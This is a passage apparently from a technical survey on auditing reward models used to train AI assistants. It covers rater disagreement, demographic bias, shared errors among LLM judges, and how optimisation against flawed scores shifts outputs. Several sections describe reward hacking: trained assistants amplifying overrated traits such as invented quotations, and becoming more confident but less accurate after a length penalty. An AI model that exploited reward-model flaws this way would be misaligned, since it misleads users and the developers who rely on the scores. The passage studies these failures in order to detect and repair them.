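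The result changes if raters aren't assigned to prompts at random. Suppose 80% of the people who label medical prompts prefer shorter responses. The longer response then wins only 30% of medical comparisons, and an auditor reports a 30-point error there. Correcting that error would make the model's predictions better for these raters but worse for users with the ordinary mix of tastes.

If the developer records each rater's taste and adds it to the input, the auditor finds the problem at once, with a violation of 0.6 × 0.30 = 0.18. But the corrected model then needs to know whose preference it is predicting, and a demographic label is often a poor substitute for a rater's actual taste. Li, Song and colleagues measure what is lost. For a given comparison, let Y be a random person's choice, B the belief or taste behind it, and G the person's recorded label. If the label affects the choice only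 through the belief, then

I(Y; B) = I(Y; G) + I(Y; B | G)

The left side is the mutual information between choice and belief, or how much knowing the belief would improve the average log score of the predictions. Conditioning on the label recovers only the first term on the right.

In the example, knowing each rater's taste provides 0.446 bits of information per comparison. Suppose half the raters are older and half younger, and 75% of the older raters but only 45% of the younger ones like detail. Knowing a rater's age instead of their taste then provides 0.038 bits, about 9% as much.

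Some groups of people can be identified from the text, and an auditor can treat them like any other group of inputs. *Rejected Dialects* (2025) gives examples where a reward model's preferred response changed when the text was in African American Language. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) kept the response identical and changed only the demographic attribute in the prompt. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B systematically gave higher scores under the white and male versions of the prompts.

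### How one score combines many raters

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects raters' choices but is missing from the reward model's input. Examples include a rater's identity, momentary lapses of judgement, and the instructions raters followed, which matter when a developer combines data sets with conflicting preferences about refusals.

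They prove that a Bradley-Terry reward model trained on such data ranks responses by their Borda count, a quantity from voting theory. A response's Borda count is the average probability that it beats the other responses. The proof assumes unlimited data in which every pair of responses is equally common, and a model that can give each response any score.

Suppose 60% of raters rank three responses A, B, C from best to worst, and 40% rank them B, C, A. The Borda counts are 0.6 for A, 0.7 for B and 0.2 for C, so B gets the highest score, although 60% of raters prefer A to either alternative. Fitting the Bradley-Terry formula to these votes gives the following predictions:

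| Pair | Actual share of votes | Predicted preference |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 42% |
| A over C | 60% | 78% |
| B over C | 100% | 82% |

Favouring B may be a sensible compromise, since nobody ranks it last. But the model is 18 points off when comparing A with B. An audit over inputs can find this error, because the error depends on which responses the raters saw. A correction to the pair, such as CaLLM's, can also repair it, but no set of single scores can reproduce all three vote shares. Borda counts also give raters a reason to lie. If the 60% falsely claimed to prefer C to B, A would come first.

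Votes also leave out how much people care. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a chatbot advises students on college admissions, and most of its users come from high-income families. These users would rather not read about Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income students. Suppose the information is a slight nuisance to 80% of users, worth −1 to each, and is worth +10 to each of the other 20%. The average benefit is +1.2, but 80% of the votes go against including the information, so the reward model learns to penalise it.

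Changing the +10 to +1 would make the average negative without changing any votes. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always recover the ranking by average benefit from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. The two rankings agree when hidden context adds the same kind of independent noise to every response. Otherwise, the developer has to decide whose preferences the model should represent and how to weigh them. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, calls deciding what to estimate the central challenge. *PEBS* (2026) notes that the usual choice, pooling everyone's votes, fits an average rater who matches no actual person.

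Siththaranjan and colleagues train a reward model that outputs a range of possible scores for each response to detect hidden context. They calculate r², the share of the variation in scores that the responses explain. On Anthropic's comparisons, r² was 0.89 for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but 0.53 for the two combined. The model was not given the instructions that applied to each comparison. No natural threshold for r² separates data with hidden context from data without it. A second version of the method, for example, gave 0.53 for the harmlessness data alone, the same as the first version gave for the mixture. The method is more useful for comparing data sets, or for finding responses with an unusually wide range of scores and reading them.

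The range can also make a reward model more cautious. An ordinary model trained on the combined data preferred the harmful response on 25.1% of prompts designed to trick a chatbot. The second version of the method, when used to score each response near the bottom of its range, cut this to 13.4%. Accuracy on the helpfulness data fell from 68.2% to 66.2%.

### A few reward functions in place of one

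Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, represent disagreement with a small set of reward functions, each with a weight. The set is pairwise calibrated to within ε if

E[(p̂ − p\*)²] ≤ ε

Here p\* is the share of raters who prefer the first response, and p̂ is the total weight of the reward functions that score it higher. In the example with three responses, two reward functions are enough to reproduce all three vote shares exactly. One ranks the responses A, B, C and has weight 0.6, and the other ranks them B, C, A and has weight 0.4.

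The method doesn't require anyone to sort the raters into groups first, and it doesn't recover the true groups. If half of all raters rank A, B, C and half rank C, B, A, every pair splits 50–50. Every pair also splits 50–50 if raters are spread evenly over all six possible rankings, so vote shares alone can't distinguish these two cases.

Finding a perfectly calibrated set is NP-hard, even with a single prompt and exact vote shares. But Halpern and colleagues prove that, for any number of raters, there is a set of about 1/ε functions that is calibrated to within ε. They also prove that a developer can discard extreme reward functions, meaning those that disagree with a large share of votes, with a limited loss of calibration. This second guarantee is loose for real data. On one set of Reddit summaries, the majority's share of the votes averaged 84%, so any single reward function must disagree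 with at least 16% of votes. If the developer wants to discard at most a quarter of the total weight, a function counts as extreme under the theorem only if it disagrees with more than 80% of votes.

In practice, the reward models are trained one at a time, each to fit the error left by the earlier ones. On four data sets, two to four models were enough to beat the best possible single function that always picks one response over the other, and improvement slowed after about six. But such a function is a weak baseline. When 60% of raters prefer one response, a function that always picks it has a squared error of 0.16, while an ordinary reward model that predicts 0.6 has none. The experiment therefore doesn't show that several reward functions are better calibrated than one model that outputs probabilities. Their advantage is that each represents a consistent set of preferences, which a developer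 can use to train a separate assistant.

The method also needs several votes on every comparison, whereas multicalibration needs only one. With four raters and a true share of 60%, chance adds 0.06 to the measured error, even for a perfect set.

### An audit across nine attributes of raters

In *Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2025) compared nine reward models with the choices of different groups of people. They used PRISM, a data set in which more than 1,500 participants talked to language models, rated the responses and described themselves. For each attribute, they calculated how often the reward model agreed with each group, then took the difference between the highest and lowest agreement rates. The table summarises their results.

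| Attribute | Median gap (points) | Range over models | Models with p < 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religion | 10.1 | 7.8–16.1 | 8 of 9 |
| English proficiency | 7.4 | 4.2–11.1 | 4 of 9 |
| Ethnicity | 6.0 | 3.5–8.4 | 9 of 9 |
| Location | 5.8 | 2.7–8.1 | 8 of 9 |
| Age | 4.4 | 1.0–5.4 | 8 of 9 |
| Education | 4.4 | 2.5–6.0 | 2 of 9 |
| Employment | 3.6 | 1.3–5.3 | 8 of 9 |
| Marital status | 3.1 | 2.0–7.3 | 7 of 9 |
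| Gender | 2.3 | 0.8–5.6 | 4 of 9 |

The differences by ethnicity and location are hard to dismiss as chance, but the size of the religion gap is less certain. Chance widens the measured gap in any search for the worst group, especially when the groups are small. If a model agreed equally often with ten groups that had 200 comparisons each, chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 10 points. One of the nine models had a religion gap of 10.1 points with a p-value of 0.22.

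A gap in agreement can also have causes other than model error. Participants wrote their own prompts, so a group may have asked harder or more divisive questions. Its members may also have disagreed more with one another, which lowers their agreement with any model. To separate these explanations, an auditor could compare groups of people on the same prompts and look at residuals instead of agreement.

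Li, Fang and colleagues tried to narrow the gaps between groups. They had language models answer controversial questions as members of different groups, then retrained two reward models to score the paired answers equally. For the one based on Llama 3.2, the average gap over the nine attributes fell from 5.5 to 3.1 points, but its benchmark scores also fell, by 5 to 11 points depending on the category. Some of the narrowing may come from the model matching every group's preferences less well, since a model that scored at random would agree with every group half the time and have no gap.

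Better calibration doesn't close such gaps either. Bisharat and colleagues used a data set that records people's gender and whether they found a text ironic. They compared a model trained on majority labels with one that predicted the full split of votes. The second model matched both men's and women's judgements better, but the difference in fit between the two groups stayed the same. A model that makes one prediction per text can't predict different answers for men and women.

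### What happens when votes become one label

Many data sets combine several votes into a majority label, which changes what calibration means. If 60% of people prefer the first response, a majority of five randomly chosen raters prefers it 68% of the time. A reward model that predicts 0.6 is perfectly calibrated against single votes, but it looks 8 points under-confident against these majority labels, and with 101 raters it would look 38 points under-confident. An auditor therefore needs to know how many votes each label combines.

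Pooled labels can also make LLM judges look better than people. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) re-examined three benchmarks for judging software. In one, six people and GPT-4 rated how well 400 descriptions of code changes explained the reason for the change. On the half where people disagreed most, GPT-4's agreement with the median human rating was 0.63 (1 is perfect and 0 is chance), while agreement among the people was 0.40.

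This comparison is unfair, because a median of six ratings is less noisy than one person's rating. When He and colleagues compared each person with the median of the other five, agreement rose to 0.57, and GPT-4's remaining lead was not statistically significant. GPT-4 kept a small but significant lead when they compared it with individual raters directly.

Selecting disputed items gives the judge a second advantage. Items are selected because these particular raters disagreed, which lowers the raters' measured agreement but doesn't affect a judge whose rating played no part in the selection. To test the effect, He and colleagues put a human in the judge's place on a set of code summaries and used the other two raters to decide which summaries were disputed. The human judge led by 0.48 on Java code and 0.39 on Python, while GPT-4-turbo led by only 0.26 and 0.30 on the same summaries.

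Across all items, the best judge from each original study agreed with the pooled labels less well than a person did, though the difference was not significant for code readability. Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 were not consistently better. These benchmarks use ratings of software, but both effects can arise whenever an evaluator pools votes or selects comparisons on which raters disagree.

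### When another model supplies the labels

Human labels are expensive, so an auditor may get them from a second model instead. This works only if the second model is right where the first is wrong. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested this with two decision models, TypeSafe's Jev and Perplexity's Decider, which return probabilities over a fixed set of answers and write no text. They compared these models with fast LLM judges from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek.

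For each decision model, Rao and Callison-Burch took the 12 most confident errors on each of seven sets of human-rated texts, 84 in total. Three LLM judges then assessed the same 84 items, giving 252 verdicts. To estimate how many errors would match by chance, Rao and Callison-Burch measured how often each judge gave the same wrong answer on other items with the same criterion and human label.

| Decision model | Verdicts that repeated its error | Share | Expected if errors were independent |
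|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 242 of 252 | 96.0% | 50.3% |
| Decider | 218 of 252 | 86.5% | 47.9% |

An audit of Jev that used these judges' verdicts as labels would therefore miss about 96% of such errors. More expensive models from the same companies repeated 94.8% of Jev's errors and 79.8% of the Decider's, so paying for a stronger model would have helped little.

Some of these may not be real errors. Among items that several people rated, the raters disagreed on 62 of Jev's 72 confident errors, so the judges may have shared a reasonable minority view. The raters were unanimous on only the other ten, too few to measure the overlap well. The judges also graded texts against written criteria, which differs from choosing between two responses.

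Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found shared errors with a larger panel and a firmer reference. Nine LLM judges from seven model families answered 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, and the reference was the majority of 100 people. The errors of two judges had an average correlation of 0.391. A standard formula converts this into the number of independent judges that would be equally informative:

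9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2

If the correlation stayed the same, adding more judges could not raise this number above 2.6. On RewardBench, where judges do choose between two responses, the nine judges were equivalent to 2.0 independent ones.

Agreement among the judges was also weaker evidence than it seemed. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 questions, though fewer than one such case would be expected if their errors were independent. They were unanimous on 319 questions and right on 90.9% of those. An auditor who saves money by asking people only about comparisons on which the models disagree would miss the 9.1% of unanimous verdicts that were wrong. Based on Kohli's figures, people labelling a random sample of 100 unanimous verdicts would probably find about nine shared errors.

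## Failures that appear when the reward model is optimised against

Every guarantee so far applies to an average over the audited comparisons. When developers then train an assistant to produce responses that the reward model scores highly, its responses stop resembling the audited ones. Suppose a reward model has a 30-point bias in favour of responses with invented quotations, and 1% of the audited comparisons have one such response. As shown earlier, this group adds only 0.3 points to the average error and passes at a tolerance of 0.01. If 40% of the comparisons between the trained assistant's responses fall in the group, the same bias adds 0.40 × 30 = 12 points, although the reward model hasn't changed.

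### How training enlarges an overrated group

Developers usually add a penalty, with strength β, for drifting away from the starting assistant. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, use the standard formula for the best possible assistant under this penalty:

new probability of a response = old probability × e^(r/β) / Z

Here r is the response's score and Z is a constant for each prompt that makes the probabilities add up to 1. For one kind of response to grow from 1% to 40% of the output, its odds must rise from 1:99 to 2:3, a factor of 66. That takes a score lead of 4.2β. At β = 0.1 the lead is 0.42 points, which corresponds to a predicted preference of 60%. A reward model that overstates the preference for one kind of response by 10 percentage points can therefore make that kind very common. Real training often stops before it reaches this optimum, so the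 shift may be smaller.

If the reward model instead underrates a kind of response by the same 0.42 points, that kind's share of responses falls from 1% to about 0.015%. An audit of the new responses would almost never include such a response, even though the assistant has nearly stopped giving a kind of answer that people liked.

### What multicalibration keeps under a shift

In 2022, Kim, Kern and colleagues, in *Universal adaptability*, asked when a predictor fitted to one population gives correct averages for another. Let w(x) be the number of times more common comparison x is in the new data than in the old. In the example, w is 40 inside the group and 0.60/0.99 = 0.61 outside it. The average residual on the new data is then

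E_new[y − p] = E_old[w(x) · (y − p(x))]

The right side has the form of a multiaccuracy violation, with the weight w(x) in place of group membership. If the protected class contains w and the predictor is multiaccurate to within α, the average residual on the new data is at most α, even if that data is unlabelled. If the class contains only an approximation to w, the bound becomes α + Δ, where Δ is the average gap between the true and approximate weights on the old data.

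Multiaccuracy is enough for this result. *HappyMap* (2023) extends the approach from estimating averages to prediction and to measuring uncertainty, and Ye and Li extend it to multicalibration. To protect the average on a group g, the class must also contain the product of g and w. All these results assume that only the mix of comparisons changes, and that people choose the first response in any given comparison as often as before.

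Kim and colleagues tested the idea on two US health surveys with different mixes of people. Over 15 years, 27.7% of adults in one survey died, compared with 17.6% in the other. A random forest trained on the first survey misjudged the second survey's death rate by 1.1 percentage points, and correcting the forest for multiaccuracy reduced the error to 0.5 points. The usual method, reweighting the first survey to resemble the second, left an error of 2.4 points. But for people aged 75 and over, the multiaccuracy correction raised the forest's error from 0.5 to 2.2 points.

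A second test exaggerated the difference between two surveys about voting by raising the odds that define the weights to higher and higher powers. Lowering β has a similar effect on the weights of an optimised assistant. An auditor that searched decision trees kept the error low when the weights also followed a tree, but left considerable errors when they followed a logistic formula.

The original audit must also be more precise when a group's weight is large. At a 40% share, the invented-quotation group contributes less than 1 point only if its bias is below 2.5 points. Estimating the bias to within 2.5 points takes about 1,500 labelled members of the group, or a random sample of about 150,000 comparisons.

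### Why optimised responses are a hard case

If the audited comparisons are pairs of responses from the starting assistant, the auditor can calculate the weights in advance. For a pair with scores r1 and r2, the weight is e^((r1 + r2)/β)/Z². The auditor can estimate Z by sampling more responses, then add the weight function to the protected class.

Ordinary calibration does not account for these weights, because the predicted preference depends on r1 − r2 while the weight depends on r1 + r2. A pair of mediocre responses and a pair of very high-scoring ones can both have a predicted preference of 0.5. An evaluator who bins comparisons by predicted preference therefore puts both pairs in the same bin, even though training makes the high-scoring pair far more common.

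The difficulty is that few of the old comparisons have large weights. The table assumes that scores for each prompt are normally distributed and measures β in standard deviations of the score. The last column gives the number of equally weighted comparisons that would be as informative as 10,000 reweighted ones.

| β | Rise in average score (standard deviations) | Old responses that score above the new average | Effective number of comparisons |
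|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 16% | about 1,350 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2.3% | about 3 |
| 0.25 | 4 | 0.003% | fewer than 1 |

At β = 0.25, a set of 10,000 comparisons would probably contain no response that scores as high as the trained assistant's average. The theorem still holds, but the auditor can't check its condition with the available data. Public test sets are worse for this check because their responses usually come from other models. Where the old data contain no similar comparisons, w is undefined and a corrected predictor can only extrapolate.

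### When removing one bias strengthens another

If a developer corrects a reward model's known bias towards one feature before training a policy against it, the policy may learn to exploit a correlated feature instead. Lamparth and colleagues call this "reward bias substitution".

They explain the mechanism with a simple model in which a response's score is a weighted sum of its features. Suppose the reward model favours both length and confident wording, and the starting assistant's longer answers tend to be less confident because they contain more hedges. Rewarding length then indirectly helps preserve the hedges, so if the developer removes the reward for length, the trained assistant's wording becomes more confident.

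In this model, removing a length term with weight a changes the average of every other feature by −a/β times that feature's correlation with length in the starting assistant's responses. The table shows four possible results when a/β = 1 and all features have a standard deviation of 1.

| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Result |
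|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.3 | 0 | +0.3 | Successful repair |
| −0.3 | −0.3 | +0.3 | +0.3 | Better answers, but a new bias |
| −0.3 | +0.3 | +0.3 | −0.3 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | +0.3 | 0 | −0.3 | Overcorrection |

All four cases can have the same reward model, repair and audit data, and differ only in the starting assistant. Lamparth and colleagues prove that an auditor can't distinguish these results using any score computed from the audit data alone, even if the auditor knows the true quality of every audited response. Adding more test categories doesn't help. The proof assumes that the audit data doesn't come from the starting assistant, which is usual for benchmarks. An auditor who studies the starting assistant's own responses can measure the correlations, but still has few examples of the responses that training will favour.

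Ranking accuracy also doesn't measure the scale of the scores, which affects the trained assistant even when the starting assistant is held fixed. If a repair halves every score, the reward model still ranks all responses in the same order. But halving the scores has the same effect on training as doubling β, so the assistant moves less far from where it started.

### A length penalty that lowered accuracy

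Lamparth and colleagues looked for substitution in practice by training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small assistant, against Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B. They used GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares several responses to each prompt and reinforces the better ones. In some runs they subtracted 4 or 8 points from the score for every 100 tokens (words or pieces of words). They ran each setting four times and tested the assistants on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, and MMLU, a multiple-choice test.

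| Penalty per 100 tokens | Average length (tokens) | TriviaQA accuracy | Average stated confidence | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 204 | 56% | 80% | 61% |
| 4 | 188 | 52% | 82% | 61% |
| 8 | 170 | 41% | 84% | 62% |

Before training, the assistant answered 56% of the TriviaQA questions correctly and stated an average confidence of 81%, so training without the penalty changed little. With the larger penalty, its answers became shorter and less accurate, and it became slightly more confident. A developer who tracked only length and MMLU would have concluded that the repair had worked.

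The loss of accuracy is clearer evidence than the shift towards confidence, because accuracy fell by 15 points while stated confidence rose by only 4. However, the 95% interval for the final accuracy was wide, at 29% to 52%. The proposed mechanism is plausible, because hedges take up words and this reward model already penalised them in the tests by Fein and colleagues. But the researchers didn't measure whether the reward for confidence caused the drop, and the penalty may have harmed factual answers in some other way. They also tested only one reward model and one assistant.

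### Repairs that pass the audit

Lamparth and colleagues then re-tested two published corrections for length bias on five reward models, using each to choose the best of 64 responses to a prompt. One correction estimates how scores vary with length and subtracts that trend. On AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, it reduced the average size of the correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037 across all responses.

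That figure pools responses to different prompts, but a developer who picks the best response compares answers to the same prompt. Within prompts, the four newer reward models now favoured shorter answers, and in three of them this bias was stronger than their earlier bias towards longer ones. The quality of the chosen responses fell for two of the five reward models and rose for two. An audit of comparisons avoids the mistake of pooling responses to different prompts, because both responses in a comparison answer the same prompt.

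The other correction, by Fein and colleagues, removes the direction that tracks length from a reward model's activations. It improved the chosen responses for four of the five reward models. The exception was the Allen Institute's model, which had a win rate of 46.2% on AlpacaEval, where 50% would mean no change. In the original audit, this model's accuracy on padded correct answers had risen by 19 points.

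Lamparth and colleagues also surveyed 30 published attempts to reduce biases in preference learning:

- Five made responses worse in at least one setting, two of them only in the new tests.
- Twelve reported better responses after optimisation but didn't measure enough other features to rule out substitution.
- Thirteen didn't measure the repair's separate effect on the quality of optimised responses.

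None of the 30 measured stated confidence after optimisation. A repair counts as a clean success only if responses improve and no other unwanted feature changes. This standard is strict, so missing it doesn't necessarily mean that a repair failed. The survey found little published evidence about side effects.

### Generating responses that fool the reward model

An auditor can test a reward model on more than stored comparisons by generating new responses. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* uses the reward model to guide this search. To find good responses that the reward model underrates, the method takes likely next tokens from a language model trained on the preference data. It scores the unfinished response with each token added and chooses one that keeps the score low and the text coherent. To find bad responses that the reward model overrates, the method takes tokens from a language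 model trained on reversed preferences and looks for high scores instead.

The experiments used 7-billion-parameter reward models trained on safety comparisons from Anthropic and PKU. Two LLM judges, Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4, checked whether each generated response was still good or bad, as intended. The method found underrated good responses more effectively than random edits or prompts based on a list of attributes. For overrated bad responses, it did about as well as those simpler methods.

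Training moves the assistant towards high scores, so bad responses that the reward model overrates matter more under optimisation than good responses that it underrates. The advantage is in finding the underrated ones, so it is less relevant here. Searching for low scores can also turn up responses that really are bad, since a sound reward model scores those low too. The LLM judges should catch such cases, but Kohli found that judges often share one another's errors, so human labels would be more convincing.

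Retraining gave some evidence that the failures were real. Reward models retrained with the generated examples lost less accuracy on average when another language model padded, repeated or misspelled parts of the test responses. Accuracy on unaltered comparisons fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on Anthropic's data and from 68.8% to 67.0% on PKU's, but with 512 test comparisons, drops this small could be due to chance.

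The method finds individual failures, not groups, and doesn't explain what caused them. The number of failures it finds also depends on how extensive the search is, so it doesn't show how often the trained assistant will produce similar responses. An auditor could look for a feature the failures share, then measure how often it appears in the assistant's output.

### Testing 26 reward models under ten perturbations

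In *Reward Auditor*, Zang, Wei and colleagues (2026) changed existing comparisons in ten fixed ways. Five altered the prompt, for example by adding typing errors or an irrelevant web link. The other five altered the responses, for example by substituting synonyms, adding detail or translating them. For each comparison, they measured how far the reward model's predicted preference for the better response fell.

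A sign-flip test checked whether an average fall could be due to chance. It flipped the sign of each comparison's change at random, recalculated the test statistic, and repeated this many times. If the perturbation has no systematic effect, the real statistic should look like the random ones. The false discovery rate was controlled across the ten tests.

On chat questions, translation significantly lowered the confidence of 22 of the 26 reward models, synonyms did so for 20, and an irrelevant web link at the end of the prompt did so for 13. Four models showed no significant fall under any perturbation. Falls were much less common on mathematics and code than on chat and safety.

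If a poor translation makes the better response less clearly better, a calibrated model should become less confident. Zang and colleagues didn't collect new human labels for the altered responses, so a fall in confidence isn't necessarily an error. The effect size is also hard to interpret, because it is the average fall divided by the standard deviation of the changes. If every predicted preference fell by between 0 and 2 points, spread evenly, the effect size would be 1.7, larger than any in the chat results.

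Zang and colleagues then tested whether the audit predicts the results of training. They chose five reward models with low measured risk and five with high, and used each to train one assistant on ordinary data and another on perturbed data. GPT-5 compared the two assistants. The rank correlation between a reward model's risk and the win rate of the assistant trained on perturbed data was −0.881.

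This is encouraging, but choosing models from the two extremes makes a strong correlation easier to get. If the audit separated the five good models from the five bad ones but ranked the models in each set at random, the correlation would still average −0.76. The training data also contained the same kinds of perturbation as the audit, so the experiment doesn't show that the audit predicts failures that arise from optimisation alone.

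The confidence of the Skywork model from the length-penalty experiment fell significantly under six of the ten perturbations. But none of the ten directly tests how confident a response sounds, so the audit could not have revealed the suspected cause of the drop in factual accuracy. The audit also averages over all chat questions, which can hide a large effect on a small group of them.

### Auditing during training

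An audit repeated during training has to use the assistant's current responses. The cheapest measurement is the change in each group's share of those responses, which requires no human labels if a program can recognise the group. In a sample of 1,000 responses, a group that grows from a 1% share to a 5% share goes from about 10 responses to about 50, so rapid growth is easy to see. The developer can then pay for labels in the growing groups and multiply each group's bias by its new share. Because the developer chooses groups after seeing earlier results, the tests need to be valid at any stopping time, like the betting method described earlier.

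Comparing old and new responses to the same prompts is especially useful because it can detect the combined effect of failures that nobody has named. If the reward model predicts that the new responses will win 90% of the time, but people choose them only 60% of the time, it has overstated the improvement by 30 points. About 200 labels are enough to find a 10-point gap, and an auditor can then search the comparisons for the groups of inputs responsible.

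Substitution may still not show up in the average gap if improvements elsewhere offset the damage. Lamparth and colleagues therefore recommend measuring several features the repair did not target, including at least length, confidence and sycophancy, and a measure of quality independent of the reward model. They also recommend reporting the spread of scores before and after a repair, and testing the repair with at least two starting assistants from different model families. Automated searches for biases can suggest more features to track, but the developer has to measure them again on the optimised responses. Each measurement applies only to the version of the assistant that produced the responses, so developers need to check most often when group shares are changing fastest.
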